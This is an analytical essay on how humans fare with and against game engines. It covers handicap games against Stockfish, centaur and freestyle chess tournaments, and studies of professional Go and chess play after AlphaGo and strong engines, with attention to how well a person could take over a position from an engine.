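The blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 at Lichess's highest level in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. They play occasional online games and estimate their tournament rating at about 1100. With an extra queen, they won nine games out of ten by avoiding wild complications and exchanging pieces whenever possible. They started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points against 18, so the same nine-point lead would count for more and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to attack with.

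With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the games. With an extra rook, titotal lost about twenty games before drawing one, and needed about thirty more for a first win, even though a rook is worth five points and two bishops are worth six. A rook starts in the corner and usually takes a long time to join the game, so until then Stockfish effectively had equal forces. In one of these games, titotal still had an extra pawn and a rook against Stockfish's knight, and saw that the knight was threatening to attack king and rook together, but moved the rook to the wrong square when only one rook move would have kept the advantage.

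An engine with any of these head starts would almost certainly win every game against the same opponent, so the takeover loss is roughly 100% minus the person's result.

| Head start | Player | Approximate result | Takeover loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | titotal | 90% | 0.10 |
| Two bishops | titotal | 50% | 0.50 |
| Rook | titotal | 2% | 0.98 |
| Knight | titotal | 0% | 1.00 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 12.5% | 0.88 |

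titotal's results are informal. They played only a few games with some of the head starts, and were learning as they went.

Nakamura's result comes from a 2025 blitz match, which he lost 14–2 despite having an extra knight in every game. His opponent was a version of Leela tuned for playing a knight down. An ordinary engine calculates on the basis of perfect replies, so when it is a knight behind, it rates nearly every move as losing and does little to favor the ones a person would find difficult. A program tuned for odds games can avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated until the person makes a mistake.

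An extra knight can be enough to beat an ordinary engine. titotal cites a grandmaster who won 80% of the games with this head start against the engine Komodo. titotal also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A thousand points would have lifted Nakamura to about 3800, above Stockfish's rating among engines, but he scored one point out of eight. The fast time limit and the tuning probably both contributed to his low score, but one match isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

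These games test whether a person can hold an advantage against a superhuman opponent, not whether they can take over an engine's position. Players start from the normal arrangement of pieces, minus one or two, and make every move themselves, so they don't have to work out the plan behind an engine's earlier moves. Another difference is that the opponent in most takeovers would be a person. On the grandmaster curve, an advantage of three pawns (the nominal value of a knight) is worth about 90% against an equal opponent with plenty of time.

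## Tournament results: the rise and decline of human-engine teams

A person can also play against a superhuman engine with the help of another engine. For some years after computers overtook people at chess, a person and an engine together seemed stronger than either alone. Commentators took this as a sign that people would remain useful alongside machines in other kinds of work too. The tournament results show how much a person could add while they still had an engine's help.

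### Advanced chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each of them had a computer running a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called the format *advanced chess*. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) writes that the idea was for the program to catch tactical blunders and leave the players free to think about strategy.

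Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. A month later, they played six games with computers and drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to be sure of that, and the players had little time to consult their programs. The match also couldn't show that either man was stronger than his computer, because no computer played alone.

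Helping a person and beating the engine are different achievements, and Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, give each a formula. Let $P(H)$ be the person's result alone, $P(A)$ the engine's and $P(H+A)$ the team's. *Augmentation* is the team's gain over the person, and *synergy* is its gain over the better of the two:

$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H), \qquad \Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}$$

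Suppose that against some opponent a person scores 0.10, an engine scores 0.60 and the two together score 0.55. Augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, is 0.45. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the two alone, is −0.05, so the engine would have done better without the person. Any player improves with a superhuman engine at hand, so the dispute about centaurs is about whether synergy is positive.

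### The freestyle tournaments

*Freestyle* chess allowed a team to use any number of engines, databases and human helpers. The largest series, the PAL/CSS tournaments, ran online eight times from 2005 to 2008. In the last one, according to the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, entrants played nine rounds in three days, with an hour per player plus 15 seconds a move. The top ten went on to a final with a prize fund of $16,000.

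Engines could enter these events alone, which allowed some comparison with human-engine teams. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reports that neither version of Hydra, a chess supercomputer many had expected to win the first tournament, reached the quarter-finals. One version ran on 32 processors, and the other ran on 16 and played without any human involvement.

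Grandmasters led three of the last four teams. The fourth, ZackS, won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), its members were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they won 2½ to 1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a partner rated above 2600 and computers of his own.

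The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position.

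The team did much of its work before the game. In the decisive third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online games between engines. When their preparation ran out, they had two minutes more on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used some of his time. Later, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The team instead moved the queen to the centre, because they thought it would force Black to reposition his queen before advancing his central pawns. They won, though the engines' move might have won too.

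Kasparov concluded from this that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general claim. Once eight teams remained, a team no better than the others had a one-in-eight chance of winning the title. According to ChessBase, the pair tried repeatedly afterwards but did not repeat their success. However, a team with a good process might also stop winning because rivals copy it.

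Later results partly supported both sides. Nickel reported that in the third tournament, in June 2006, few of the favourites by chess rating beat the specialists in computer-assisted play. An entrant described as an engine player tied for first in the main stage with the team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka. Three copies of Rybka playing without human help reached the tie-breaks.

A year later, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but only sixth in the ten-player final, which Rajlich's team won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Rajlich was Rybka's programmer and knew it better than anyone, so his team's win shows what an engine's programmer could add, which is probably more than most players could.

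*Modeling the Centaur* counts a centaur team as the winner of all eight tournaments. This is good evidence that the best centaurs beat the engines of the time, but weaker evidence that adding a person helped a typical team. Centaurs also differed from lone engines in their hardware, their opening preparation and the number of engines they consulted.

### Centaurs compared with engines alone

Regan, whose score curves relate engine evaluations to human results, compared the quality of moves by human-engine teams and by engines playing alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by engines between 2005 and 2008. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and half from long matches run by a group called CEGT. Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, graded every move.

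The first measure was how often a player chose Stockfish's move. If centaurs and engines had been equally good, each should have supplied about half of the best performances. Centaurs supplied far more:

| Best performances by agreement with Stockfish | Centaurs | Engines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Top 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Top 100 | 85 | 15 |

On the other two measures, which count how much evaluation a player lost per move, centaurs supplied slightly less than half of the best performances. This was mostly because of the engines' results in the CEGT matches, which were better than their results in the computer championships. Engines also had more time in the CEGT matches than freestyle teams had in their games. An engine had two hours for its first 40 moves, while a freestyle team had between 70 and 110 minutes, even if it spent all its time on those moves.

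Centaurs could match Stockfish more often and still lose as much per move if their other moves were worse. The lists are not enough to confirm this, because they rank the performances separately on each measure. Another possible explanation is that a team playing the move several engines agree on will probably match one more engine too, whether or not its people add any insight.

Regan had earlier done the same study using Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have made their moves look better than they were. Using Stockfish 4 avoids most of this bias, since only an ancestor of it existed when those teams played. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it may have underrated some moves that a team had analyzed more deeply. The study also measures the quality of moves rather than the results of games. It suggests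 that centaurs were at least competitive with the engines of 2005 to 2008, but it doesn't show a clear advantage.

### Which skills mattered

If people contributed chess understanding, stronger players should have made stronger centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by following 112 players across three kinds of tournament: those without computers, those for centaurs, and engine tournaments, where people selected and tuned an engine but left it to play by itself.

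In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 centaur games, the rating had no detectable effect on winning and a negligible effect on losing. In 122 engine games, it had no detectable effect on either.

Past success as a centaur did predict results. Krakowski and colleagues rated players on their earlier centaur games, and a typical difference in this rating raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Predicting results from earlier results is somewhat circular, so as a check they also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

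Players who did well as centaurs were not especially strong at chess. The researchers found the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their data, and ten of those 12 had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1994, below the usual standard for an expert. Some players won repeatedly. Anson Williams won the seventh PAL/CSS tournament in 2007 and an advanced chess event in Benidorm a few months later, and Alvin Alcala won another freestyle cup in 2011 and again in 2013.

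These findings are the best support for Kasparov's claim about process. However, the rating of a team's engine also failed to predict the team's results, although a stronger engine must help. This is probably because everyone could get a strong engine cheaply, so engine ratings varied too little for any effect to show. Human ratings varied much more, which makes this explanation less plausible for them. Still, the players' ratings averaged a little above 1800, so the study can't show whether someone who barely knew the rules could have done as well.

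It also compares centaurs with one another rather than with engines, so the humans in the better centaurs may only be doing less harm to the engine's play.

The differences between players were shrinking. Disproportionately bad moves were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in ordinary ones, and more games ended in draws. The last column of the table gives the rating advantage of a player who draws the average share of games and wins all the rest.

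| Tournament | Games drawn | Average length in half-moves | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without engines | 39% | 80 | 246 points |
| Centaurs | 54% | 100 | 173 points |
| Engines alone | 77% | 140 | 81 points |

As draws become more common, even a player who never loses can gain less from being better.

### A model of the team

A simulation can separate a person's judgement from their hardware or preparation, which tournament records can't do. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein divided the work of a human-engine team, or centaur, into forming opinions about the best move and deciding whose opinion to follow.

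Maia, set to a rating of 1900, supplied a human-like move, and a Leela network supplied an engine move. Neither used search. The team played the move if both were the same, and otherwise a *manager* chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish from 500 openings.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The table shows the team's score with different managers and its synergy, which here means its gain over Maia's own score.

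| Who chose between the moves | Team score | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.400 | |
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.352 | |
| A strong Stockfish with minimal search | 0.478 | +0.08 |
| The same Stockfish at its best search depth | 0.501 | +0.10 |
| A network trained on the team's results | 0.544 | +0.14 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent | 0.799 | +0.40 |

Searching more deeply barely improved the strong Stockfish's choices as the team's manager, although at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, as an engine does when advising a club player.

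The trained network did better without seeing the recommended moves. It saw only the position and learned from results which partner to choose. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it was predicting the two moves internally. It had learned something about chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack, but they could not reduce its choices to a simple rule. Features such as material and king safety each explained little, and a manager limited to a weighted sum of them always chose the same partner. A person might therefore learn when to trust an engine without being able to explain how.

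Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed, replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, and used stronger opponents. The Stockfish manager and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone with the first network, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still gained a considerable advantage even in the most unequal team, usually by following Leela and choosing Maia's move only in a few important positions.

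They take this as evidence that a much weaker partner can still help, if someone could identify the right moments to follow its advice. But the oracle, unlike any centaur, plays out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and then picks the one that led to the better result. If each move led to a win or a loss by an independent coin flip, someone who could see both outcomes in advance would win three-quarters of the time, even if the two advisers knew nothing useful about the position. Part of the oracle's advantage must come from this foresight, and a second engine might have provided as much of it as Maia did. Replacing Maia with an equally weak program that doesn't imitate people would show how much the human-like moves contributed.

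### The decline

The PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, just as engines were pulling ahead. Strong players also seem to have lost interest. In the data Krakowski and colleagues collected, the average rating of centaur players fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. The researchers think strong players left because chess skill no longer brought success, although smaller prizes might have had the same effect.

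In 2014, the playing site Infinity Chess held a Freestyle Battle in which entrants could choose before every round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. This allowed a more direct comparison than most tournaments do, but because entrants chose for themselves, a difference in results could come from who chose which option. According to some accounts of centaur chess, an engine playing alone won the site's 2017 event. That claim is unconfirmed, and one tournament would not be enough to show whether centaurs or engines alone are stronger.

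Human-engine teams have lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. Nearly all games in the federation's recent world championships have ended in draws.

We would expect this many draws if people no longer added anything, but also if they still added a little and both sides defended well enough to draw. If 95% of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 52.5%, an advantage of about 17 rating points. Over a championship of a dozen or so games, luck could easily hide a difference that small.

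The evidence for a decline in human-engine teams is mostly indirect. The advantage of good teams over engines alone shrank until it was barely measurable in tournaments, but the evidence includes no large, controlled match in which teams lost to the same engines playing without them.

### Whether people still add anything

Defenders of the centaur argue that a person who is free to follow the engine on every move can always do as well as the engine, so a sensible centaur should never do worse and might occasionally do better. They also point to particular games, such as a correspondence game in which the position was blocked and the only way to win was to force the opponent to advance a pawn. An engine would have had to look about 30 moves ahead to see that this was possible, but a person could find the plan by reasoning that the opponent would run out of other moves.

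*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes an online comment in which the essayist Gwern takes the opposite view. Gwern argued that engines were bound to keep improving and that people would soon become a liability to the team. He thought the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if research on computer chess had not slowed after Deep Blue or if the tournaments had continued. In Go, he thought it lasted a year at best. A strong player could perhaps have spotted the error that lost AlphaGo a game against Lee Sedol in 2016, but by the 2017 match with Ke Jie the program was too far ahead for a person to help.

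Both arguments can be right, because the first describes the best possible centaur and the second describes real ones. Suppose that an override gains $g$ when the person is right and loses $l$ when the person is wrong. If the person is right with probability $q$, overriding pays only if

$$q > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

When engines still made large mistakes, the gain from a correct override, $g$, and the loss from a wrong one, $l$, might both have been 0.10, so a person needed to be right just over half the time. If a better engine reduces $g$ to 0.01 while $l$ stays at 0.10, the person has to be right more than ten times in eleven. These numbers are invented, but stronger engines are likely to raise the accuracy a person needs. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the human in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve the engine's choice and many to make it worse.

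A person working with a very strong engine therefore does best by almost never overriding it. This is safe, but the person contributes almost nothing and loses a little time entering the moves. To do better, they would have to recognise the few positions where the engine is wrong. Such positions exist, since even superhuman engines have blind spots that people can see, but the results from simulated managers show how hard it is to identify when overriding the engine would help.

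Another objection is that extra computing would help the engine as much as a person does. When an engine doesn't search far enough ahead to find a person's plan, a faster computer or a longer search may find it. Hardware did not decide everything in the freestyle years. One later finalist, a Danish mathematician rated 2163, qualified on a below-average computer and knew of another finalist with a worse one. But those results come from a time when engines made more mistakes that people could correct.

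A fair test today would give an experienced correspondence player and a novice the same computers, with the novice only running the engine and entering its moves. If the expert did no better over many games, it would be hard to argue that their judgement added anything. The test would need unusual openings that produce fewer draws, or the result would probably be a tie whether or not the expert's judgement helped.

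People may still help without choosing moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that people now contribute by selecting, tuning and directing the engines. The results of Krakowski and colleagues fit this, since players with a better record in engine tournaments lost fewer of them, even though the engine made every move. In the formulas, though, a well-tuned engine that beats a badly tuned one is a better $P(A)$. Whether the tuning counts as synergy depends on whether the comparison is with the engine as its developers released it or as the person set it up.

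It is unclear how far these results apply beyond games. One commenter on avturchin's post thought that games with limited options and no hidden information were a poor guide to other human activities. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when the lesson was encouraging. A meta-analysis that Ciancarini and Pareschi cite found that AI help improved people's performance on average, but that human-AI teams did not on average beat the better of the person or the AI alone.

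### From centaurs to takeovers

The decline of centaurs (human-engine teams) shows only how much a person's corrections improve an engine's play. It doesn't show whether people can still take over from engines, because a centaur keeps the engine's help throughout the game.

Human-engine teams could have declined without any change in how well people play alone. Suppose that, from a given position against some opponent, an engine would average 0.70 points and a person playing alone would average 0.55. A stronger engine would average 0.80. With the stronger engine, the person's corrections are less useful and the takeover loss grows from 0.15 to 0.25, but the person still averages 0.55 alone.

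Success as a centaur, or human-engine team, is not good evidence that people can take over from the engine. Cramton and Stephen won against a field that included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. By the Elo formula, they would be expected to score about three points in a thousand games against such opponents without engines. If their computers had failed in a promising position, they would probably have lost most of their advantage within a few moves. The León match shows the same thing at the top level, since Topalov drew with Kasparov using an engine a month after losing every game to him without one.

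Centaur results are more relevant to *when* a person should take over. The players who handled engines well were mostly not the strongest chess players, so the person best able to judge that an engine has gone wrong may be unable to play the resulting position, while a grandmaster who could play it may step in at the wrong time. A team could try to combine the two, but in freestyle tournaments the engine was still available after deciding to take over, so teams never had to find out whether the handover would work.

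A modified freestyle tournament could measure how well people take over from engines. Organisers would switch off one team's engines at a random move and let its human members finish the game against an opponent of known strength. In matching games, the engine would play on from the same positions against that opponent. The difference between the human and engine results would be the takeover loss, and comparing it across players would show whether it is smaller for good centaurs than for good chess players.

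## Game records over decades: human skill after AlphaGo and strong chess engines

Professional Go players' unaided moves improved after strong programs arrived, at least in the first fifty moves or so. Elite chess players' moves improved gradually, with no sudden change among the best players when a new kind of engine appeared. This is evidence against the idea that years of studying with engines eroded the skill needed to take over from them, since that loss should have made players' unaided moves worse.

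### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned most from engines in that part. For each human move, KataGo chose the move it would have played itself and estimated the probability of winning after both. The quality score is

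$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where $W$ is the win probability in per cent. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100, and a player whose move gives away 3 percentage points scores 97.

The researchers estimated how scores changed over time while allowing for differences between individual players, so that a change in who was playing would not look like a change in skill. The trend was nearly flat for 66 years, not gradually upward as they had expected, and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and programs of similar strength became available. The typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points.

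This score uses KataGo's evaluations, so it measures how good a move would be if KataGo played on. A professional who switched to the moves KataGo rates highest would score higher even if those moves were harder for a person to follow up. But the score seems to reflect more than a change in which moves professionals prefer. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study of Korean professionals, found that winners played closer to the engine's standard than losers did.

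### New moves and memorised moves

The 2023 study also measured novelty. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their collection, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game whose first new move is move 10 scores 50. The score should fall gradually over time, because as the collection grows, players have to go further into a game to reach a new sequence. It fell for decades, then jumped after AlphaGo.

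The first new move in a game also became much better. The table shows average quality in percentage points, compared with other moves before AlphaGo.

| Type of move | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move in the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0.00 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Leaving the known path used to cost a professional about 0.6 percentage points. Afterwards it cost only about 0.1.

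Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their play. But the new moves can directly explain very little of the overall rise. Each game has only one new move among the 60 examined, so the extra improvement in those moves raises the average by less than 0.01 percentage points. Novelty may have helped indirectly, or studying with engines may have made players both more adventurous and more accurate.

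Players may have memorised some engine moves without understanding them, but copying the engine's best move cannot explain their whole improvement. When the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose in much the same way. This matters because memorised moves would not help a person take over from an engine once the game left the memorised sequence.

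Memorisation could still explain part of the improvement. Professionals studied with several engines, and a move memorised from one program might not be KataGo's first choice. A check that excludes only KataGo's first choices would leave that move in, and it would still score well.

Another check covered moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. Their play improved in this range too. But Go players also learn standard sequences for a single corner (joseki), which they can use even when the rest of the board is new. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) shows the same five-move sequence appearing at different points in two games, one from 1916 and one from 2017.

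The closest test of a takeover was how players replied when their opponent first departed from the engine's sequence. A player who had only memorised that sequence would have no prepared reply. Replies at that point also improved after AlphaGo, which is fairly good evidence of understanding, although a diligent player could also have memorised the answers to common mistakes.

In a separate test of whether copying from engine games explained the rise in novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from such games to the collection. They dated the moves just before AlphaGo's victory, so that an idea copied from those games would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty barely changed.

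### What players could learn from

The 2020 study dates the improvement more precisely. It covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Their play hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee. It improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero, a free program built on the same ideas, became available.

AlphaGo's games showed players only which moves it had chosen. With Leela Zero, they could see how it evaluated any position and how it would reply to a different move. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an engine's reasoning than from its moves alone. But the open programs also gave players far more material than AlphaGo's published games did, so the quantity may have mattered too.

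Some professionals could not use the new programs because they were doing military service at the time, and they did not improve. This is the best evidence that engines caused the change, because it compares people in the same profession over the same period. However, soldiers probably had less time for Go of any kind, so the comparison is imperfect.

### Which players and which moves improved

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first publicly available program stronger than any person came out, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.76 points on average, and eventually by as much as 1.3. Over each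 player's fifteen moves, the average improvement adds up to about 11 percentage points, though the opponent was usually improving too.

Much of the gain came from avoiding serious errors, which the researchers defined as moves that lowered the win probability by at least 10 points. Professionals at every level gained, and the weaker ones gained most. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones. The researchers had no record of who used an engine, so they treated youth as a rough sign of heavier use. Some older players must have studied with engines too, so the difference between the age groups would understate the effect of engine use.

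Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, shows signs of a similar levelling. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI narrowed the performance gaps between professionals of the same age. But the study relies on winning rates, and every win for one professional is a loss for another, so it can't show whether shogi players as a whole became stronger.

For takeovers, the part of the game matters more than the player's age. In the Korean records, the gap between people and the engine in the first 50 moves narrowed, but the gap from move 51 to move 140 showed no visible change. People also fall furthest short of the engine in these middle moves. The stones are in contact by then, and players have to attack, defend and count territory at the same time. Shin and colleagues suspect that such positions are too complicated, and vary too much between games, for players to draw general lessons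 from them.

A professional who takes over from an engine at move 60 is therefore probably about as good at the fighting that follows as a professional was in 2015. Professionals have improved since then mostly in the part of the game before move 60.

### How much the openings changed

Opening play has changed less than the rise in novelty might suggest. Beheim studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves because they largely determine the kind of opening. Players have tried 256 combinations, counting symmetrical ones as the same, but eight account for 90% of the games.

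Beheim measured change by comparing how often players chose each combination from one year to the next. The difference spiked in 2018 and then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. By contrast, players in the early twentieth century replaced openings that had been standard for hundreds of years with radically different ones.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Professionals can keep the same first two moves and still change what they play at move 8. They can also leave the old sequences early and then converge on a few new ones. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge of the game advanced while the diversity of play declined in professional games from 2003 to 2021.

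People and engines had also been converging before AlphaGo. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 300 years of human games in which a modern engine agreed with the players' moves more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017. This type of engine learned with little or no human play to copy, so the long rise suggests that people had found many of the same ideas by themselves. An engine's openings should look less foreign to a professional today than AlphaGo's did in 2016.

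### Strategic tension in Go

Later in the game, familiarity depends less on particular sequences than on how much remains unsettled. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much remains unsettled by adapting the network measure of strategic tension from chess.

Go stones don't attack one another directly as chess pieces do, so the nodes of the Go network are groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are empty areas that neither side clearly controls. KataGo forecasts who will own each intersection on the board, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The researchers place an extra stone on a random empty intersection and see how the forecast changes. If the forecasts for two parts of the board tend to shift together, those parts depend on each other, and the researchers give them a strong link in the network.

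The strength of the link between parts $i$ and $j$ is

$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i\,\Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

$d_{ij}$ is the distance between parts $i$ and $j$, and $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills, so links between distant parts count for less late in the game. The middle term averages the product of the two shifts in ownership, $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, over several random stones. When the link joins two groups, the factors $E_i$ and $E_j$ give more weight to groups close to capture, and when it joins a group to a zone, they give more weight to large zones. As in chess, strategic tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links.

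Suppose Black has a weak group next to an area that White hopes to turn into territory. If the group escapes, White's area shrinks, and if White secures the area, the group may die, so neither player can evaluate the group and the area separately. Tension is high when the board has several such pairs, because a single stone can change the prospects of all of them.

In professional games, total tension over the first 200 moves was roughly level from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its 1980–2007 level. The estimates use about 150 games for each four-year period, and the upward trend is statistically significant (p = 0.002).

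AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first promising search-based programs, such as Crazy Stone, appeared around the time the rise began. But Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone below 2000 on a scale where the best human players were around 3800, so professionals had little reason to imitate it. The internet is another possible cause. Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since it arrived, well before programs were worth copying.

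General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because in Go tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners' games have the most tension because beginners fight at close quarters and leave many groups in danger. To distinguish this from the tension in professional games, the researchers also recorded the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. On both measures, recent professionals are close to engines playing equally strong opponents, and far from beginners.

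Leela Zero's games had only slightly more tension than professionals' games after 2016. A collection of games from computer tournaments had much more, but many of those games were between programs of very different strength, which produces high tension by itself. Leela Zero's games are therefore the better guide to what a person would face when taking over from a strong engine.

A professional who takes over such a position today should therefore find about as much unresolved in it as in their own games, whereas a professional in 2000 would have been used to less. This removes one source of difficulty, but the professional may still not know what to do, because two positions with the same tension can require quite different plans.

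### Errors in the middlegame

Cerioli and colleagues also counted errors, defined as moves that lost more than three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. The tournament programs made errors on 21% of their moves, against 5% for the professionals, but this gap was an artefact of how programs play once a game is decided. A program that is winning easily gives up points for safety, and one that is losing hopelessly often plays on where a person would resign.

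The researchers therefore followed each game only until one side's chance of winning passed 90%. The programs' error rate fell to 2.1%, while the professionals' was 4.4%. More importantly for takeovers, the programs' error rate stayed roughly constant through the game, while the professionals' varied.

| Stage of the game | Professionals' errors per move |
|---|---|
| Moves 1–40 | Almost none |
| Moves 80–150 | About 5–10% |
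| Moves 170–190 | Approaching 15% |

Each player makes about 35 moves between move 80 and move 150, so at these rates a professional who took over at move 80 would make two to four errors in that span. The chance of making none would be about 17% at the lower rate and 2 or 3% at the higher one. Strong programs can turn an opening lead of 1.5 to 2 points into a nearly certain win, so a single error of more than three points could erase the engine's entire lead. Against another professional, either player could usually still win, since the opponent would make errors too.

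Complexity may not be the only reason for the rise. Players get tired, and late in a game they often have only a short fixed time for each move. KataGo's ratings may also favor programs over people, because most modern programs resemble KataGo. The error counts cover only professionals after 2016, so they don't show whether middlegame errors became more common as tension rose. The Korean records suggest that they didn't, because the average quality of middlegame moves stayed about the same.

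### Elite chess since 1985

Chess engines and the best human players both improved gradually over decades. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021. For each year, they included the twenty highest-rated players, the twenty best under 20 and the twenty best over 65, along with their opponents. They excluded fast games, the first ten moves of each game, and everything after move 60.

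The quality of top players' moves was fairly steady until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice grew by only about 2%.

The researchers looked for sudden changes by fitting models that allowed a jump at an unknown date. The best juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, when home computers and the internet were giving them strong opponents and access to millions of games. The top players' accuracy showed no jump at all, either then or after neural-network engines appeared in the late 2010s. Players over 65 improved from the mid-2010s, but their improvement began before the new engines were available, and the data included few of their earlier games.

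Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed his style. Between 2018 and 2020 he went 125 games without a loss. Yet by Stockfish's standard, his play in 2018 and 2019 was slightly less accurate than at his peak in 2012 and 2013. He may have learned to create positions that his opponents handled badly, which would not raise his accuracy as graded by an engine.

Bilalić and colleagues think the new engines made little difference in chess because players already had superhuman engines to learn from. Engines had passed the best human players by the mid-2000s, and neural networks added less than 30 rating points to a lead of several hundred. In Go, programs went from amateur level to far beyond the world champion within a few years, so players suddenly had much more to learn.

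Earlier chess computers could help only players weaker than themselves. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) uses the fact that players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had no similar access until 1989. According to Choi and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka found that the computers helped weaker players who had few chances to train with other people. The best players could still beat these machines, which were more practice partners than teachers.

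The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that increase over the same decades will be correlated. The twenty top players also changed from year to year, so the study describes the level of the elite as a whole and could miss players who lost skill and dropped out of the group.

Memorisation is a problem here too, because leaving out the first ten moves does not remove all of a grandmaster's preparation, which can last until about move 20. If engines have helped players memorise longer lines, measured accuracy could rise without players' judgement improving. Repeating the analysis from move 25 would help to distinguish better judgement from memorisation.

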